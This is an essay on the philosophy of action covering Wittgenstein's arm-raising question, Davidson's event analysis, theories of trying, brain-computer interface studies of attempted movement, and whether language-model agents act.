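# Trying, doing and causing: what intentional action is, and whether artificial systems act

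## Raising an arm and an arm going up

The philosophy of action is the study of what people do, as distinct from what merely happens to them. Its questions include what makes a piece of behaviour somebody's action, what it is to do something intentionally or for a reason, and how actions fit into a world of causes and effects. Plato and Aristotle worked on such questions, but the modern discussion very often starts from a question Ludwig Wittgenstein asked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). When a woman raises her arm, her arm goes up. Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the fact that her arm goes up from the fact that she raises it.

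A person cannot raise her arm unless it goes up, but it can go up without her raising it, because a nurse lifts it, say, or because somebody tickles her in her sleep and it jerks. So there is a difference, and it seems we ought to be able to say what it is. Wittgenstein noted that a person does not have to wait for her arm to go up in the way she has to wait for a pounding heart to settle. He also asked what is left if we subtract the fact that her arm goes up from the fact that she raises it, and added in brackets the possible answer that it might be the feelings in her muscles and joints. That answer is not promising, since she would have many of those feelings if she were awake while the nurse lifted her arm.

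### Happening, activity, action

When a nurse lifts a sleeping patient's arm to slide a cuff under it, the nurse is active and the movement merely happens to the patient. Hyman's *Three Fallacies about Action* uses the old terms "agent" for whatever brings about a change and "patient" for whatever undergoes it. These are roles, so a boxer is an agent when he lands a punch and a patient when he takes one. Activity in this wide sense doesn't require a mind. Wind bends branches, soap removes grease, and a motorised sling could raise the arm in place of the nurse. Still, most people feel that there is a difference between a sling and a cat stalking a bird. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* says that the cat acts in a sense in which a fire burning a log does not.

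The patient, still asleep, then pulls the blanket up over her shoulder. Her arm goes up without anyone else moving it. Hyman counts this as an action of hers, though not a voluntary one. Later, awake and at a meeting, she puts her arm up to vote, and she clearly does so intentionally.

The blanket case is awkward because whether the sleeper acts depends on how we define action. An action is usually defined as something an agent does, as opposed to something that happens to her or in her. Donald Davidson, in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection of papers written mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, also required that what she does be intentional under some description. His example was spilled coffee. A man who empties his cup on the floor, meaning to spill his coffee, spills it intentionally. If he thinks the cup holds tea, spilling the coffee is still his action, because he meant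 to empty the cup, but he did not spill coffee intentionally. If somebody jogs his hand, the spilling is not his action. It is doubtful whether a sleeper means to do anything, so Davidson's test probably excludes the blanket case, which Hyman counts as an action.

English does little to mark these distinctions. "He spilled the coffee" is correct in all three cases. Davidson noted that a person is the subject of an active verb in "I danced", but also in "I swooned" and "I contracted malaria", and he found no grammatical test for which verbs describe actions. We can therefore infer little about whether X acted from a sentence of the form "X did such-and-such".

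### Donald's toast

"She raised her arm" and "her arm went up" both seem to report events. An event is a particular occurrence, with a time, a place, causes and effects. Ruben (2018), in *The Metaphysics of Action*, includes being countable and identifiable among the marks of a particular. We can count the arm-raisings at a meeting, for example, and ask whether the one the secretary saw was the one that decided the vote.

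Yet sentences about action do not appear to mention events. "Donald buttered the toast" mentions a man and some toast. Davidson argued that an event is in there all the same, and his argument starts from a puzzle about inference that he credited to the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Consider this sentence, the Encyclopedia's version of Davidson's example:

Donald buttered the toast in the bathroom at midnight.

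Anyone who accepts the full sentence must also accept "Donald buttered the toast in the bathroom", and therefore "Donald buttered the toast". Each step only drops a phrase, and the inference is obvious. But suppose a logician treats "buttered" in the shortest sentence as a relation between two things, a man and some toast. In the next sentence it relates three things, because a bathroom is added, and in the full sentence it relates four. These are three different relations with the same spelling, and no rule of logic leads from one to another.

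Kenny objected to solving the problem by reading the short sentence as an abbreviation, with unstated blanks for the place and the time, because nobody could say how many blanks to leave. The sentence might also need a blank for the instrument, since Donald may have used a knife, and another for how he held the toast, which may have been between the toes of his left foot.

Davidson's solution was to put the event itself into the sentence. The full sentence amounts to this: there was an event, and it was a buttering, and Donald did it, and it was done to the toast, and it was in the bathroom, and it was at midnight. In logical notation, where ∃x means "there is at least one thing x such that":

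∃x (Buttering(x) & By(x, Donald) & Object(x, toast) & Location(x, bathroom) & Time(x, midnight))

Each phrase is now a separate condition on x, joined to the others by "and", so an event that meets all five conditions also meets any four of them. Dropping the condition about time leaves the claim that Donald buttered the toast in the bathroom, and dropping the place as well leaves the claim that he buttered the toast. These inferences need only elementary logic, and the number of phrases can grow without limit, because each new phrase adds another condition on the same event.

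The analysis also blocks an invalid inference. Suppose Donald buttered the toast in the bathroom at dawn and again in the kitchen at midnight. He buttered it in the bathroom, and he buttered it at midnight, but he did not butter it in the bathroom at midnight. On Davidson's account, this is because the two butterings are separate events, and neither took place both in the bathroom and at midnight.

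Some adverbs don't fit Davidson's analysis. In his own example, a man called Jones buttered the toast "slowly, deliberately", and Davidson set both words aside. "Slowly" is a problem because a woman who swims the Channel in fifteen hours has made a slow crossing but a fast swim, and one event can hardly be both slow and not slow. "Deliberately" raises a different problem. Jones might have buttered the toast in the bathroom, with a knife, at midnight, by mistake. Saying that he did it deliberately relates his action to his beliefs and attitudes, which is a different kind of information from where he did it.

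Davidson's analysis helps with Wittgenstein's question, but only partly. It classes actions as events and explains how we can say several things about one action. But it applies equally to events that are not actions, such as eclipses. It treats "her arm went up at noon" the same way as "she raised her arm at noon", so it cannot explain the difference between them. It also leaves open whether her raising her arm and the arm's rising are one event or two, which philosophers dispute.

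Some of them also doubt that "event" is the right category. Donald may be buttering the toast when a scream makes him drop it, so that he never finishes buttering it. While he is buttering, he can speed up or get distracted, which he can no longer do once the event is finished. According to the Encyclopedia, those who find this persuasive say that actions are processes, which unfold over time and which an agent can steer as they unfold. For example, someone whose arm is halfway up can still decide not to raise it further.

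### Reasons and intentions

If the remainder is not in the arm, it may lie in the woman's mind, and in particular in her reasons. On Davidson's definition, which most later writers start from, a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. In the simplest case these are a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He used "desire" very broadly, to include a sense of duty, a taste for loud company, and even a man's lifelong urge to drink a can of paint. The man need never think that drinking it is worth doing, even while he does it.

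Davidson applied the definition to a driver who raises his arm, an example he took from the philosopher A. I. Melden. The driver wants to signal a turn and believes that raising his arm out of the window will signal it. Once we know this, we can make sense of the movement and also describe it as signalling.

But suppose the driver also has a stiff shoulder. He would like to stretch it, and he knows that raising his arm would do that. He now has two pairs of desire and belief that each make sense of the movement, yet he may have raised his arm only to signal. So someone can have a reason that fits an action without acting for that reason. Something has to make the "because" true in "he raised his arm because he wanted to signal". Davidson's answer is that the reason causes the action, and this is the basis of what philosophers call the causal theory of action.

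People can also have desires and beliefs that favor an action without performing it. A man may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, yet not visit one for years. He lacks an intention to go. Davidson at first hoped to explain intentions away in terms of reasons. He later gave this up, using the example of a trip to London that he wanted to make the following week but did not intend to make, because it would interfere with things he wanted more.

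The philosopher Michael Bratman has given the fullest account of what an intention adds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a holiday. Someone with one holiday a year thinks Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie equally good and can't decide between them. Forming the intention to go to Daytona Beach settles the matter, even though she still thinks the two places equally good. It also leads her to plan further, about hotels and how long to stay. This planning requires that she not reconsider the intention every morning, since there is no point in booking a room for a trip she expects to cancel. When the time comes, the intention guides what she does. Not every intention is formed so far in advance. The driver who sees his turning and puts his arm up has an intention in signalling, but he may have made no plan beforehand.

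### Is the subtraction fair?

One answer is that raising an arm is the arm's going up plus a suitable desire and belief, or plus an intention. Many philosophers have thought that some answer of this form must be right. Others think the question itself is misleading, because it assumes that an action consists of simpler parts that we could in principle separate. The Encyclopedia calls this assumption the "additive" or "decompositional" conception of action.

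Everyone in this dispute agrees that raising an arm differs from the arm's merely going up, but some doubt that the difference is a separate component that could be added to the arm's going up. Everything red is coloured, and many coloured things are not red, but the only thing that can be added to being coloured to make something red is redness itself. Raising an arm might be related to the arm's going up in the same way. The component usually proposed is an intention to raise one's arm. This strengthens the doubt, because the content of that intention already includes the idea of raising, which the analysis was supposed to build from simpler parts.

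Wittgenstein's nearby remarks suggest that he did not expect anything to be left over when one subtracts the arm going up from raising the arm. He said that a wish is not an instrument by which one gets one's arm to move. A few paragraphs later he imagined a man who decides to pull a bell at five o'clock, and asked whether we should say that when the clock strikes, the man's arm makes this movement, or that he raises his arm. The first description makes the man a spectator of his own decision taking effect. It invites him to add "and look, my arm is going up", which people do not say. (How people know what they are doing without watching themselves do it is discussed under the name of practical knowledge.) This is an interpretation, since *Philosophical Investigations* does not state its conclusions. The chapter *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* shares it at least in part.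 It treats the question of what is left over as rhetorical, and says the mistake is to take "she intended it" as a report of an earlier mental act or cause.

The colour comparison shows that the sum need not have an answer, but it does not prove that there is none. Somebody could still give an account of the extra ingredient, though to meet the objection it would have to do so without mentioning acting. It may also be that we can describe and recognise action but cannot analyse it into a movement plus something else.

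### What engineers call an agent

In computing, people use the word "agent" more freely. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by Chai and Railton (2025), treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. A system has more agency the better it can represent its surroundings and options, direct its resources at goals, estimate the value of the behaviours open to it, select among them, plan over time, learn when results differ from expectation, and do all of this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no agency by this measure. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts itself up to check for dust has enough that Chai and Railton see little reason not to call it an agent. A program that only labels photographs does not normally count as an agent, because it does nothing beyond making predictions.

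Most systems that engineers now call agents are built around a language model, a program that, after training on enormous quantities of text, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. By itself, the model can only output text, so engineers wrap it in an ordinary program that lets the text have other effects. When the output contains a command in an agreed format, such as to search the web, delete a file or make a payment, the wrapper passes the command to outside software and adds the result to the text that the model continues from. A model running in such a loop is a language-model agent. Many models also write out reasoning before they give an answer or issue a command, which engineers call the chain of thought.

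None of this settles whether such a system acts in the sense in which the voter acts and the sleeping patient under the nurse's hand does not. Chemists rightly call soap a cleansing agent because it brings about a change. The engineers' sense of "agent" requires much more, but it requires a set of capacities, and whether a system that has them wants, believes or intends anything is a further question. Chai and Railton's "goals" and "expected value", which sound like desire and belief, may in a given machine be a number that the program maximises and a table of estimates. It takes an argument to show that these give the system a reason for acting, and also to show that they do not. A system could fall well short of the voter and still do more than soap does, but Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that philosophers have mostly taken human intentional action as their model, which makes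 it hard to give a positive account of more elementary kinds of agency.

A language-model agent's chain of thought can show that a reason for a command was available, but not that the agent issued the command because of it. Suppose the agent writes that the disk is full and that deleting the old logs would free some space, and then issues the command to delete them. What it wrote has the form of a reason, since it gives an end and a belief about the means. But the driver with the stiff shoulder had two reasons of that form and acted on only one of them.

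## A patient whose arm was held down, and what trying is

In the 1850s the French physician Octave Landry described a man who had lost the feeling in his limbs. The man could move a limb well as long as he watched it. With his eyes closed he could still move it when asked, but he could not tell whether the movement was large or small, or whether it had happened at all. If Landry prevented a movement the man intended to make, the man did not notice, and supposed that the limb had gone where he meant it to go. William James quoted this report in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) to show that we need sensations to guide us through a series of movements.

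Philosophers have since turned the report into a story. A doctor blindfolds the patient and asks him to raise his arm at a signal. When the signal sounds, the doctor holds the arm down without the patient knowing. When the blindfold comes off, the patient is surprised to see that his arm has not moved.

James's passage on Landry's patient does not mention surprise. That detail may come from the case he quoted just before it, of a boy whose only sources of feeling were his right eye and his left ear. The boy's doctor, Adolf Strümpell, reported that when a handkerchief came off the boy's eyes, the boy was astonished at the odd posture other people had put him in. The boy also thought he was opening and shutting his hand while somebody held it still. Both patients believed they had made a movement they had not made, and the philosophical arguments mostly depend on that belief.

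Readers can produce a mild version of the illusion with an experiment that James took from the physiologist Sternberg. The reader lays a palm on a table, with the forefinger over the edge and bent back as far as it will go, and tries to bend the last joint of that finger without looking. The joint doesn't bend, but it seems to. James attributed this to habit. We have felt nearly every movement we have willed, so when no sensation contradicts us, we imagine the usual feeling.

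### From a mistaken belief to an event

The doctor seems to have carried out Wittgenstein's subtraction by taking away the arm's going up. The arm stays down, and yet it would be wrong to say that the patient ignored the request. Brian O'Shaughnessy, in a paper of 1973, and Jennifer Hornsby, in her book *Actions* (1980), both used the case to argue that there are such things as tryings. The philosopher Helen Steward retraces their reasoning in a review of Ruben's *The Metaphysics of Action* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. It goes roughly like this:

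1. The patient believes that he has raised his arm. He is wrong, and what explains his mistake is that he tried to raise it.
2. So "I tried" is true of him, and true of a particular moment, just after the signal.
3. Something in the world at that moment must make it true.
4. Whatever it is, it had causes, such as his decision to move at the signal, and effects, such as the messages that travelled down his nerves.
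5. A thing that occurs once, at a particular time, with causes and effects, is an event. So there was an event of trying.

Someone could object that the patient only intended to raise his arm and never tried to. Ruben, in *The Physical Action Theory of Trying* (2015), replies that an intention would not explain the patient's surprise. People often intend to do something at once and then, out of weakness or inertia, don't do it, and they are not surprised to find it undone. The patient might instead have falsely believed he had tried. Ruben thinks that a person who believes he has tried is always right. This is a strong claim, but he also makes the more modest point that anyone who disagrees should explain how a rational person comes to make such a mistake. James's appeal to habit does not explain the mistake, since the habit he describes links *willing* a movement with feeling it.

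Philosophers call it naked trying when someone tries to do something and performs no action at all. Landry's patient is not the clearest example, because his muscles probably contracted under the doctor's hand. Kirk Ludwig, in *Let me go and try*, imagines that somebody has secretly injected him with succinylcholine, a drug that stops nerve signals from reaching the muscles. He decides to raise his arm, but it doesn't even twitch. Some philosophers, including Thor Grünbaum, deny that a paralysed person can really try to move. Ludwig answers with the more ordinary case of people who see somebody wiggle their ears, try to do the same, and ask whether it worked, even though no relevant muscle has moved.

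Trying is different from feeling effort. Ruben quotes a patient with partial paralysis who knew what he was trying to do with his fingers but felt no effort. Other paralysed patients report heaviness or strain. The physiologists who collected these reports assumed that both kinds of patient were trying.

### Trying to toast a bagel

Suppose the doctor repeats the test and this time leaves the arm alone. The signal sounds and the arm goes up. As far as the patient can tell, he does the same thing both times, and it would be strange if the doctor's grip affected whether he tried. In a similar example, Arthur Danto dials Jones's number, fails to reach him, and says that he will try again. If he gets through the next time, he has done nothing differently.

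This line of thought leads to what philosophers call the ubiquity of trying, the thesis that whoever does something intentionally tries to do something. Wittgenstein denied it, writing, "When I raise my arm, I do not usually try to raise it." His view fits ordinary speech, in which we say that people try when an obstacle is in the way or success is in doubt. *Are you trying?* gives the example of a man who toasts a bagel every morning. Slicing the bagel may take some trying, but it would be odd to say that he tries to toast it.

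The usual reply comes from Paul Grice, who pointed out that a remark can be true and still be misleading. Listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the conversation calls for. If someone says "he tried to toast it", knowing that he toasted it, she says less than she knows, and her listeners will infer that something went wrong. On this view, the remark is odd because of what saying it suggests, and its oddness is no evidence about whether the man tried. O'Shaughnessy compared it to "the president is sober this morning", which would also be odd to announce, though presumably true. *Are you trying?* questions the comparison. The announcement is odd because it suggests that the president is drunk on other mornings, which would be shocking, whereas it would not be shocking to learn that the man usually toasts his bagel without trying.

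O'Shaughnessy also argued from the case of an onlooker who wrongly believes that something will stop the patient from raising his arm. "I don't know whether he'll manage it," she says, "but he will try." He then raises it with ease. It seems that she was right that he would try, and her doubts can hardly have altered what he did. Since there could be an onlooker like her for any action, O'Shaughnessy concluded that people try whenever they do what they intend. Ludwig isn't sure, because the onlooker's remark can be reasonable given what she believes without being true. If Ludwig decides to lie in bed for an extra half hour on a Saturday, a friend who thinks he is a compulsive early riser might say that he is trying to lie in bed. But Ludwig thinks it would sound very strange to say that she knows he is trying to.

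Some of this disagreement is about the word "trying", which in "I can beat him without even trying" means something like trying hard. Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, set that use aside and adopt a very permissive one, on which a person can try without effort and while knowing full well that he will succeed. As evidence that we move our fingers by trying to, they suggest polling a room. They expect that at least as many people would say they had moved their fingers by trying to as would say they had moved them intentionally. People who have never read Grice might not answer that way. But the case of the repeated test doesn't depend on how people use the word, and it gives good reason to think that whatever was true of the patient when the doctor held his arm was also true of him when the doctor let go.

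None of this shows what trying is, or even that there are events of trying. Ruben accepts that trying is ubiquitous but denies that there are any such events.

### A pump, a flood barrier and a sluice

O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby placed trying inside the agent. O'Shaughnessy called it the mental "pineal gland", after the organ in the brain where Descartes thought mind and body meet. In his early paper he took it to be an act of will, and an ingredient in larger actions such as raising an arm. Hornsby held that all actions are tryings and that tryings are inner events. She thought a trying that leads to nothing, as in paralysis, need not be an action.

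This account fits the patient's case, since the inner event happens whether or not the arm moves. But it places an act of will between deciding to move and moving, and Ludwig doubts that there is one. If people performed acts of will on purpose, they would intend to perform them, and he finds no such intentions in himself. And if we can will something without first willing to will it, it is unclear why we couldn't move an arm without first willing to move it. A defender could claim only that something goes on in a person when an intention takes effect, without calling it an act. That claim is much harder to deny, but it is weaker than O'Shaughnessy's.

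Other philosophers, including Richard Taylor, George Wilson and Timothy Cleveland, have identified trying with a physical action. On their view, if someone tries to stop a flood by starting a pump, the attempt is the act of starting the pump.

Ruben objects that a person may try once by doing several things. Suppose that a man can stop a flood only if he starts a pump, lowers a barrier and closes a sluice, and that none of these has any effect without the others. He makes one attempt but performs three actions. If the attempt were identical with both starting the pump and closing the sluice, those two actions would be identical with each other, and they are not. Dividing the attempt into periods of time and matching each with one action does not help, because he might lower the barrier with one hand while he closes the sluice with the other.

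Ruben thinks an attempt is not the sum of the actions, because a sum in the logician's sense could not have had different parts. He imagines two people arguing over whether Edmund Hillary forged a route through the Khumbu Icefall on his 1953 attempt on Everest. They are arguing about one attempt, but if an attempt were a sum of actions, each would have a different attempt in mind. This argument counts only against sums of that strict kind. Ruben himself remarks that the First World War could have had one battle fewer and still have been the same war, and an attempt might be made up of actions in the way that a war is made up of battles. He replies that we don't ordinarily think of tryings as having parts, but a mountaineer would find it quite ordinary to call the icefall the worst part of the attempt.

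Failed attempts are a harder problem for the physical theory. If the man tries to lower the barrier and it sticks, his trying can't have been his lowering the barrier, because he didn't lower it. The theorist can say that his trying was turning a handle or, if the handle jams too, moving his hand. Moving a hand is normally a basic action, meaning one that a person doesn't do by doing something else, so the theorist can't appeal to a more basic action. But a paralysed person who tries to move his hand fails even to do that, so there is no physical action that his trying could be.

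Wilson and Cleveland reply that activity in the brain is left. They hold that the paralysed man performs this activity and intends it to make his arm rise, though he has no idea what it consists of. Ruben sees no reason to think the man has this intention, and he denies that brain activity is something a person does. Someone who moves her arm might be said to fire her neurones unintentionally by moving it, but the paralysed man does nothing on purpose that the firing could accompany. Steward finds this argument too hasty. O'Shaughnessy's view was that the trying is itself an action, so the absence of muscle contraction and arm movement does not show that the man did nothing.

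### Filling in a blank

Ludwig thinks that both sides are looking for something that does not exist. In his view, "I tried to open the door" is short for "I did something with the intention of opening the door", where "did something" stands in for a more specific description, such as "turned the knob" or "kicked the panel". He says that asking what tryings are is like asking what doing-somethings are. We use "tried" to give a person's aim while leaving open whether she achieved it, and knowing her aim is useful if we want to help her or stop her.

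Following Ruben, he supports this with evidence from grammar. We can speak of a man's violent opening of the door, or of his several openings of it, but not of "his violent trying to open the door" or "his tryings to open the door". "Trying" is not used like a noun for a kind of event that we could describe and count. The trouble with this evidence is that "attempt" is used that way. We can speak of "his three violent attempts to open the door", and an attempt to open a door seems to be the same thing as trying to open it.

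Ludwig's account also requires that anyone who tries to do something intends to do it. Suppose someone offers a woman a million euros to try to run a mile in under five minutes, whether or not she succeeds. She has an excellent reason to try but apparently no reason to run the mile in that time, so it seems she could try without intending to succeed. Holguín and Lederman think people can do this. Their own example is a person who pushes a brick wall as hard as he can to show that he can't push it over. If he were only pretending to try, the demonstration would be a fraud. Ludwig accepts that such people really try, but insists that they also intend to succeed. If trying requires an intention, the money is a reason to form that intention. We don't *say* that we intend to do what we think is impossible, but he again explains this by Grice's principle, since listeners would take us to expect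 success.

Ludwig argues that even the paralysed man does something with the intention of raising his arm, because "doing" covers more than action. A person asked what she was doing can truthfully answer that she was snoring, falling downstairs or getting sunburnt. When the signal sounds, the man's intention to raise his arm goes into operation. Ludwig counts this as a doing, though not an action. It takes place under the guidance of the intention and for the purpose of carrying it out, which he suggests is what "with the intention of" has to mean here. This reading also excludes mere preparation, so someone who buys a can of paint intending to paint her house is not yet trying to paint it.

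So Ludwig also accepts that something happens inside the paralysed man, with a cause and at a particular time. Unlike those who think trying is an inner event, he does not identify trying with what happens there. It fills the blank in the man's case, but when someone kicks a door, the kick fills it.

He leaves open whether an intention and a deed are enough for trying. A man has seen someone flap his arms in front of a door just as it happened to open, and now he flaps his own arms in front of it. The man would say that he was trying to open the door. An observer might say that he only thinks he is, because flapping has nothing to do with opening doors. If the observer is right, trying also requires the intention and the deed to be connected in some way that makes sense.

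### What the patient would have done

Ruben agrees with Ludwig that there are no events of trying, but he explains the word differently. On his theory, whether someone tried is a matter of what he would have done in other circumstances. With some refinements left out, the theory is this:

A person tried to F if and only if, were conditions C to obtain, he would have F-ed intentionally.

Conditions C are roughly the conditions for success. As Ludwig summarises them, the person keeps the same favourable attitudes to F-ing and has enough skill, and nothing blocks or prevents him. The "if" works as it does in "the glass would have broken if somebody had dropped it", which can be true even if nobody ever drops the glass.

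Suppose that, at the moment of the signal, the patient still wishes to do as the doctor asked, but the doctor's hand is not holding his arm down. He has the skill to raise it, since Landry found that he could move his limbs with his eyes closed. He would surely have raised his arm intentionally, so he tried. The drugged man also tried, by the same test with the drug removed. A patient who hears the signal and fully intends to comply, but lets the moment pass out of lethargy, did not try, because his arm would have stayed where it was even without the hand. The test gives the right answer in all three cases without mentioning an event of trying.

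Other cases are harder for the theory. A contrary patient might strain against the doctor's hand but lose interest the moment he felt it was gone. He plainly seems to be trying to raise his arm, yet without the hand he would not raise it. Philosophers call such cases "finkish", because bringing about the conditions the theory mentions would change whether the person is trying. Impossible actions raise another problem. A teacher might try to trisect a 60-degree angle with a straightedge and compass to show her class that it can't be done. Mathematicians have proved that it can't, so there are no conditions under which she would succeed. *A conditional theory of trying* (Ruben, 2016) answers five objections, including those from finks and impossible actions. Ruben says he has "spilled much ink" over what to include in conditions C, and how well the theory survives depends largely on that choice.

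### Alice at the door

Davidson's argument from "at midnight" to an event of buttering appears to work for trying as well. If a man suddenly tried to open the door, it seems that there was an attempt and that it was sudden. Ruben began arguing against this in 2013, and Jonathan Payton defended it in "Attempts". Ruben replied to Payton in *Reply to ‘attempts’* (2022).

Their main example is "Alice tried to open the door noisily", which has more than one meaning. Alice may have been aiming to open the door noisily, in which case she fails if it opens silently. This reading is not a problem for Ruben, because the noise belongs to what she would have done if she had succeeded. But she could also have wanted only to open the door and made a noise while trying. Payton says that here the noise belongs to the attempt, so there must be an attempt for it to belong to.

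Ruben attributes the noise to other things. If Alice was singing at the top of her voice as she tried the door, then Alice was noisy. If the key screeched in the lock, then her turning of the key was noisy, and that was an ordinary action that would have led to her opening the door had conditions been right. Payton had anticipated this reply and asked why her turning of the key should not count as the attempt, and how Ruben can bring in an action here when he insists that people sometimes try without performing any. Ruben answers the first question by saying that he wants one account of trying for all cases, and in naked trying there is no action for the attempt to be. He answers the second by saying that the adverb brings in the action. "Alice tried to open the door" does not imply that she did anything, but adding "noisily" does, because a noise has to come from her or from something she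 did. He compares this to winning a football match, which means scoring more goals than the other side, although winning *elegantly* does not mean scoring more elegant goals. An adverb can change what a sentence requires in ways that we could not predict from the sentence without it.

Payton and Ruben also disagree about what we see when we see someone try. If Charlie saw Alice try to kiss Beth, and David saw it too, Payton says that "it" is the attempt. It can't just be Alice, since Charlie could see her without seeing her try if he were under the table and could see only her feet. Ruben says they saw an action of hers, either a kiss or something she took to be a means to one, such as leaning forward. He adds that nobody can see a person try when there is no action, as in complete paralysis, although a bystander might work out *that* she is trying from the look on her face.

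Speed is harder for Ruben to explain, since a paralysed patient can presumably try quickly or slowly, though there is no action that could be quick. He says that "quickly" then measures the time between two other events. For Landry's patient, these might be the request and the start of his false belief that his arm is moving. Payton objects that some paralysed people form no such belief. Ruben replies that he never meant this example to cover every case, and that the context will supply a suitable pair of events each time. Perhaps it will, but it is natural to say that the trying came quickly after the request, and Ruben has to find a substitute for the trying in each case.

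Ruben thinks that both accounts can deal with the sentences, and he does not claim to have refuted Payton. He thinks we should prefer his account because it needs fewer kinds of thing. If there are no tryings, we need not ask whether they are mental or physical, where they are, or what they cause. That is a fair reason to prefer his theory if the two are otherwise equal, but it would be a weaker one if his theory left something out.

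### Trying to try

If trying were one more thing that people do, it should be possible to try to do it and fail. Ludwig thinks "I am trying to try to open the door" sounds odd, and that his account explains why. On that account, the first step towards doing something with the intention of opening the door is also the first step towards opening it, so trying isn't a separate thing that someone could attempt and fail to do.

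Holguín and Lederman go further. They hold that anyone who tries to try to do something thereby tries to do it, and that anyone who tries to do something also tries to try to do it. They suspect that trying and trying to try are the same thing. For the first claim, suppose somebody asks a man whether he tried to lift a rock with his mind, and he answers, "No, but I tried to try." He might have scrunched up his face differently, but it's hard to see how that would have turned a failure to try into trying. For the second, suppose a friend advises him to try to try something impossible, because it's liberating. He can follow the advice by trying to push over a wall.

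Holguín and Lederman take most trouble over an objection about a yoga class. The teacher tells her students not to try to breathe from the diaphragm but to let it happen naturally. One student tries to obey, but finds himself trying to breathe from the diaphragm. It seems that he tried without trying to try, and was even trying not to try. They answer that a person can try to do a thing and try not to do it at the same time. A darts player may have learnt that she hits the bullseye only when she tries to miss it by aiming a foot too high, so she tries to hit it by trying not to. If they are right, trying is the one thing a patient can't try and fail to do, even when a doctor is holding down his arm.

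This does not mean that people can always try. Holguín and Lederman imagine a chip, implanted in someone's brain by a neuroscientist, that causes a fatal stroke as soon as it detects the activity that would normally come before a certain attempt. The person dies before she can try. They don't use the example against Ruben, but it shows how carefully he has to choose his conditions. Suppose the attempt is to raise her arm. The chip prevents her arm from going up, and without it she would raise her arm intentionally, so Ruben's formula seems to count her as having tried. To avoid this, he would have to imagine away only the things that stop a person who is trying from succeeding, and not those that stop her from trying. It is not obvious how to draw that line without already knowing what trying is.

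Steward's objection to the theory is similar. Suppose the patient would have raised his arm if the doctor had not held it down. Surely that is because everything the raising needed *from him* was already in place, which it could not have been unless something had happened that we might as well call his trying. Ruben explains the trying by what the patient would have done, but Steward suspects that the trying explains why he would have done it.

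Ruben replies that many truths have nothing in particular that makes them true. General truths are perhaps like this, and statements about what would have happened may be as well. He adds that trying could not be what makes conditions C obtain, which is right, since the patient's trying does not remove the doctor's hand. But this does not answer Steward's worry. The doctor is holding down the arm of the patient who tried and the arm of the lethargic patient who let the moment pass. Neither arm moves, but only the first patient would have raised his arm if he had been free. It is very hard to believe that the two did not differ in some way *at the time*. Ludwig remarks that his own account provides an actual basis for Ruben's conditional, as almost any account of trying would.

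O'Shaughnessy was probably right that something in the world made "I tried" true, but he was too quick to conclude that it was an event of trying. Steward mentions that some activity in the patient's nervous system might have made it true that he tried without being identical with his trying.

### Reading an attempt from the brain

Neuroscientists can now detect attempted movements in the brains of people whose bodies do not carry them out. They implant small arrays of electrodes in the cortex, record the activity of nearby cells while a person attempts various movements, and train a program to identify each movement from that activity. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports on a man left paralysed and barely able to speak intelligibly by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. The program turned his attempts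 to speak into text and let him control a cursor. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. In tests where he attempted to say words shown on a screen, the program identified more than 99 per cent of them correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000.

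A smaller study from 2025, *Multi-gesture drag-and-drop decoding in a 2D iBCI control task*, bears more directly on what trying is. Two participants in BrainGate2, a clinical trial of such implants, attempted hand gestures and sustained them for one, two or four seconds. The researchers recorded from the left precentral gyrus, a strip of cortex that controls movement. One program identified which gesture a participant was attempting, and another detected only whether the participant was attempting one at all. Gestures became much harder to identify when they lasted more than a second. The researchers got better results by running both programs in parallel.

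These findings make it hard to maintain that paralysed people cannot try to move. They also support O'Shaughnessy's claim that when a person tries, something happens at a definite time and has effects, since one of the effects can be a sentence on a screen. They do not settle whether trying is an event in the brain. A program that predicts what a man is trying to say shows that his trying is correlated with a pattern of brain activity, which every account of trying leads us to expect. O'Shaughnessy could call the activity the trying itself, and Wilson could call it an action that the man performs. For Ludwig it could be the man's intention going into operation, and for Ruben it could be part of the reason why he would have spoken if his muscles had worked.

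Some of the results count against simply identifying trying with the recorded activity. A person who keeps attempting to make a fist for four seconds is presumably trying to do the same thing throughout, yet the activity that distinguishes a fist from other gestures becomes less distinct after the first second. The electrodes sample only a small patch of cortex, so the trying might still be identical with some wider activity that stays constant. Another difficulty comes from earlier recordings cited in *Optimal location for gesture decoding in the sensorimotor cortex*. Responses in these areas are strongest when people carry out a movement, weaker when they attempt it and weaker still when they only imagine it. Imagining that one raises an arm is not a faint way of trying to raise it, so signal strength cannot be what makes the activity a case of trying.

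Suppose a technician used the electrodes to produce in a man's cortex exactly the pattern that appears when he tries to say "water", but at a moment when he didn't want to say anything. It seems wrong to say that he tried to say "water", much as it would be wrong to say that a sleeper raised her arm when someone's tickling made it jerk. If so, whether any pattern of activity in that part of the brain amounts to trying depends partly on what caused it.

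## Flipping a switch and alerting a burglar, and how many things were done

A man comes home at night and, by moving one finger, flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Davidson, who introduced the case in 1963, thought the man performed one action, which we can describe in four ways. Other philosophers think he performed four actions, and some think that alerting the burglar was a larger action that included flipping the switch.

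### What the man meant to do

The man flipped the switch intentionally but did not alert the burglar intentionally. If these were the same action, it seems that one action would be both intentional and not intentional, which is a contradiction. Davidson avoided this by following Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that actions are intentional only *under a description*. The same action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. For example, when Hamlet stabs the man hiding behind a curtain, he means to kill the man behind the curtain but doesn't mean to kill Polonius, even though that man is Polonius and there is only one killing.

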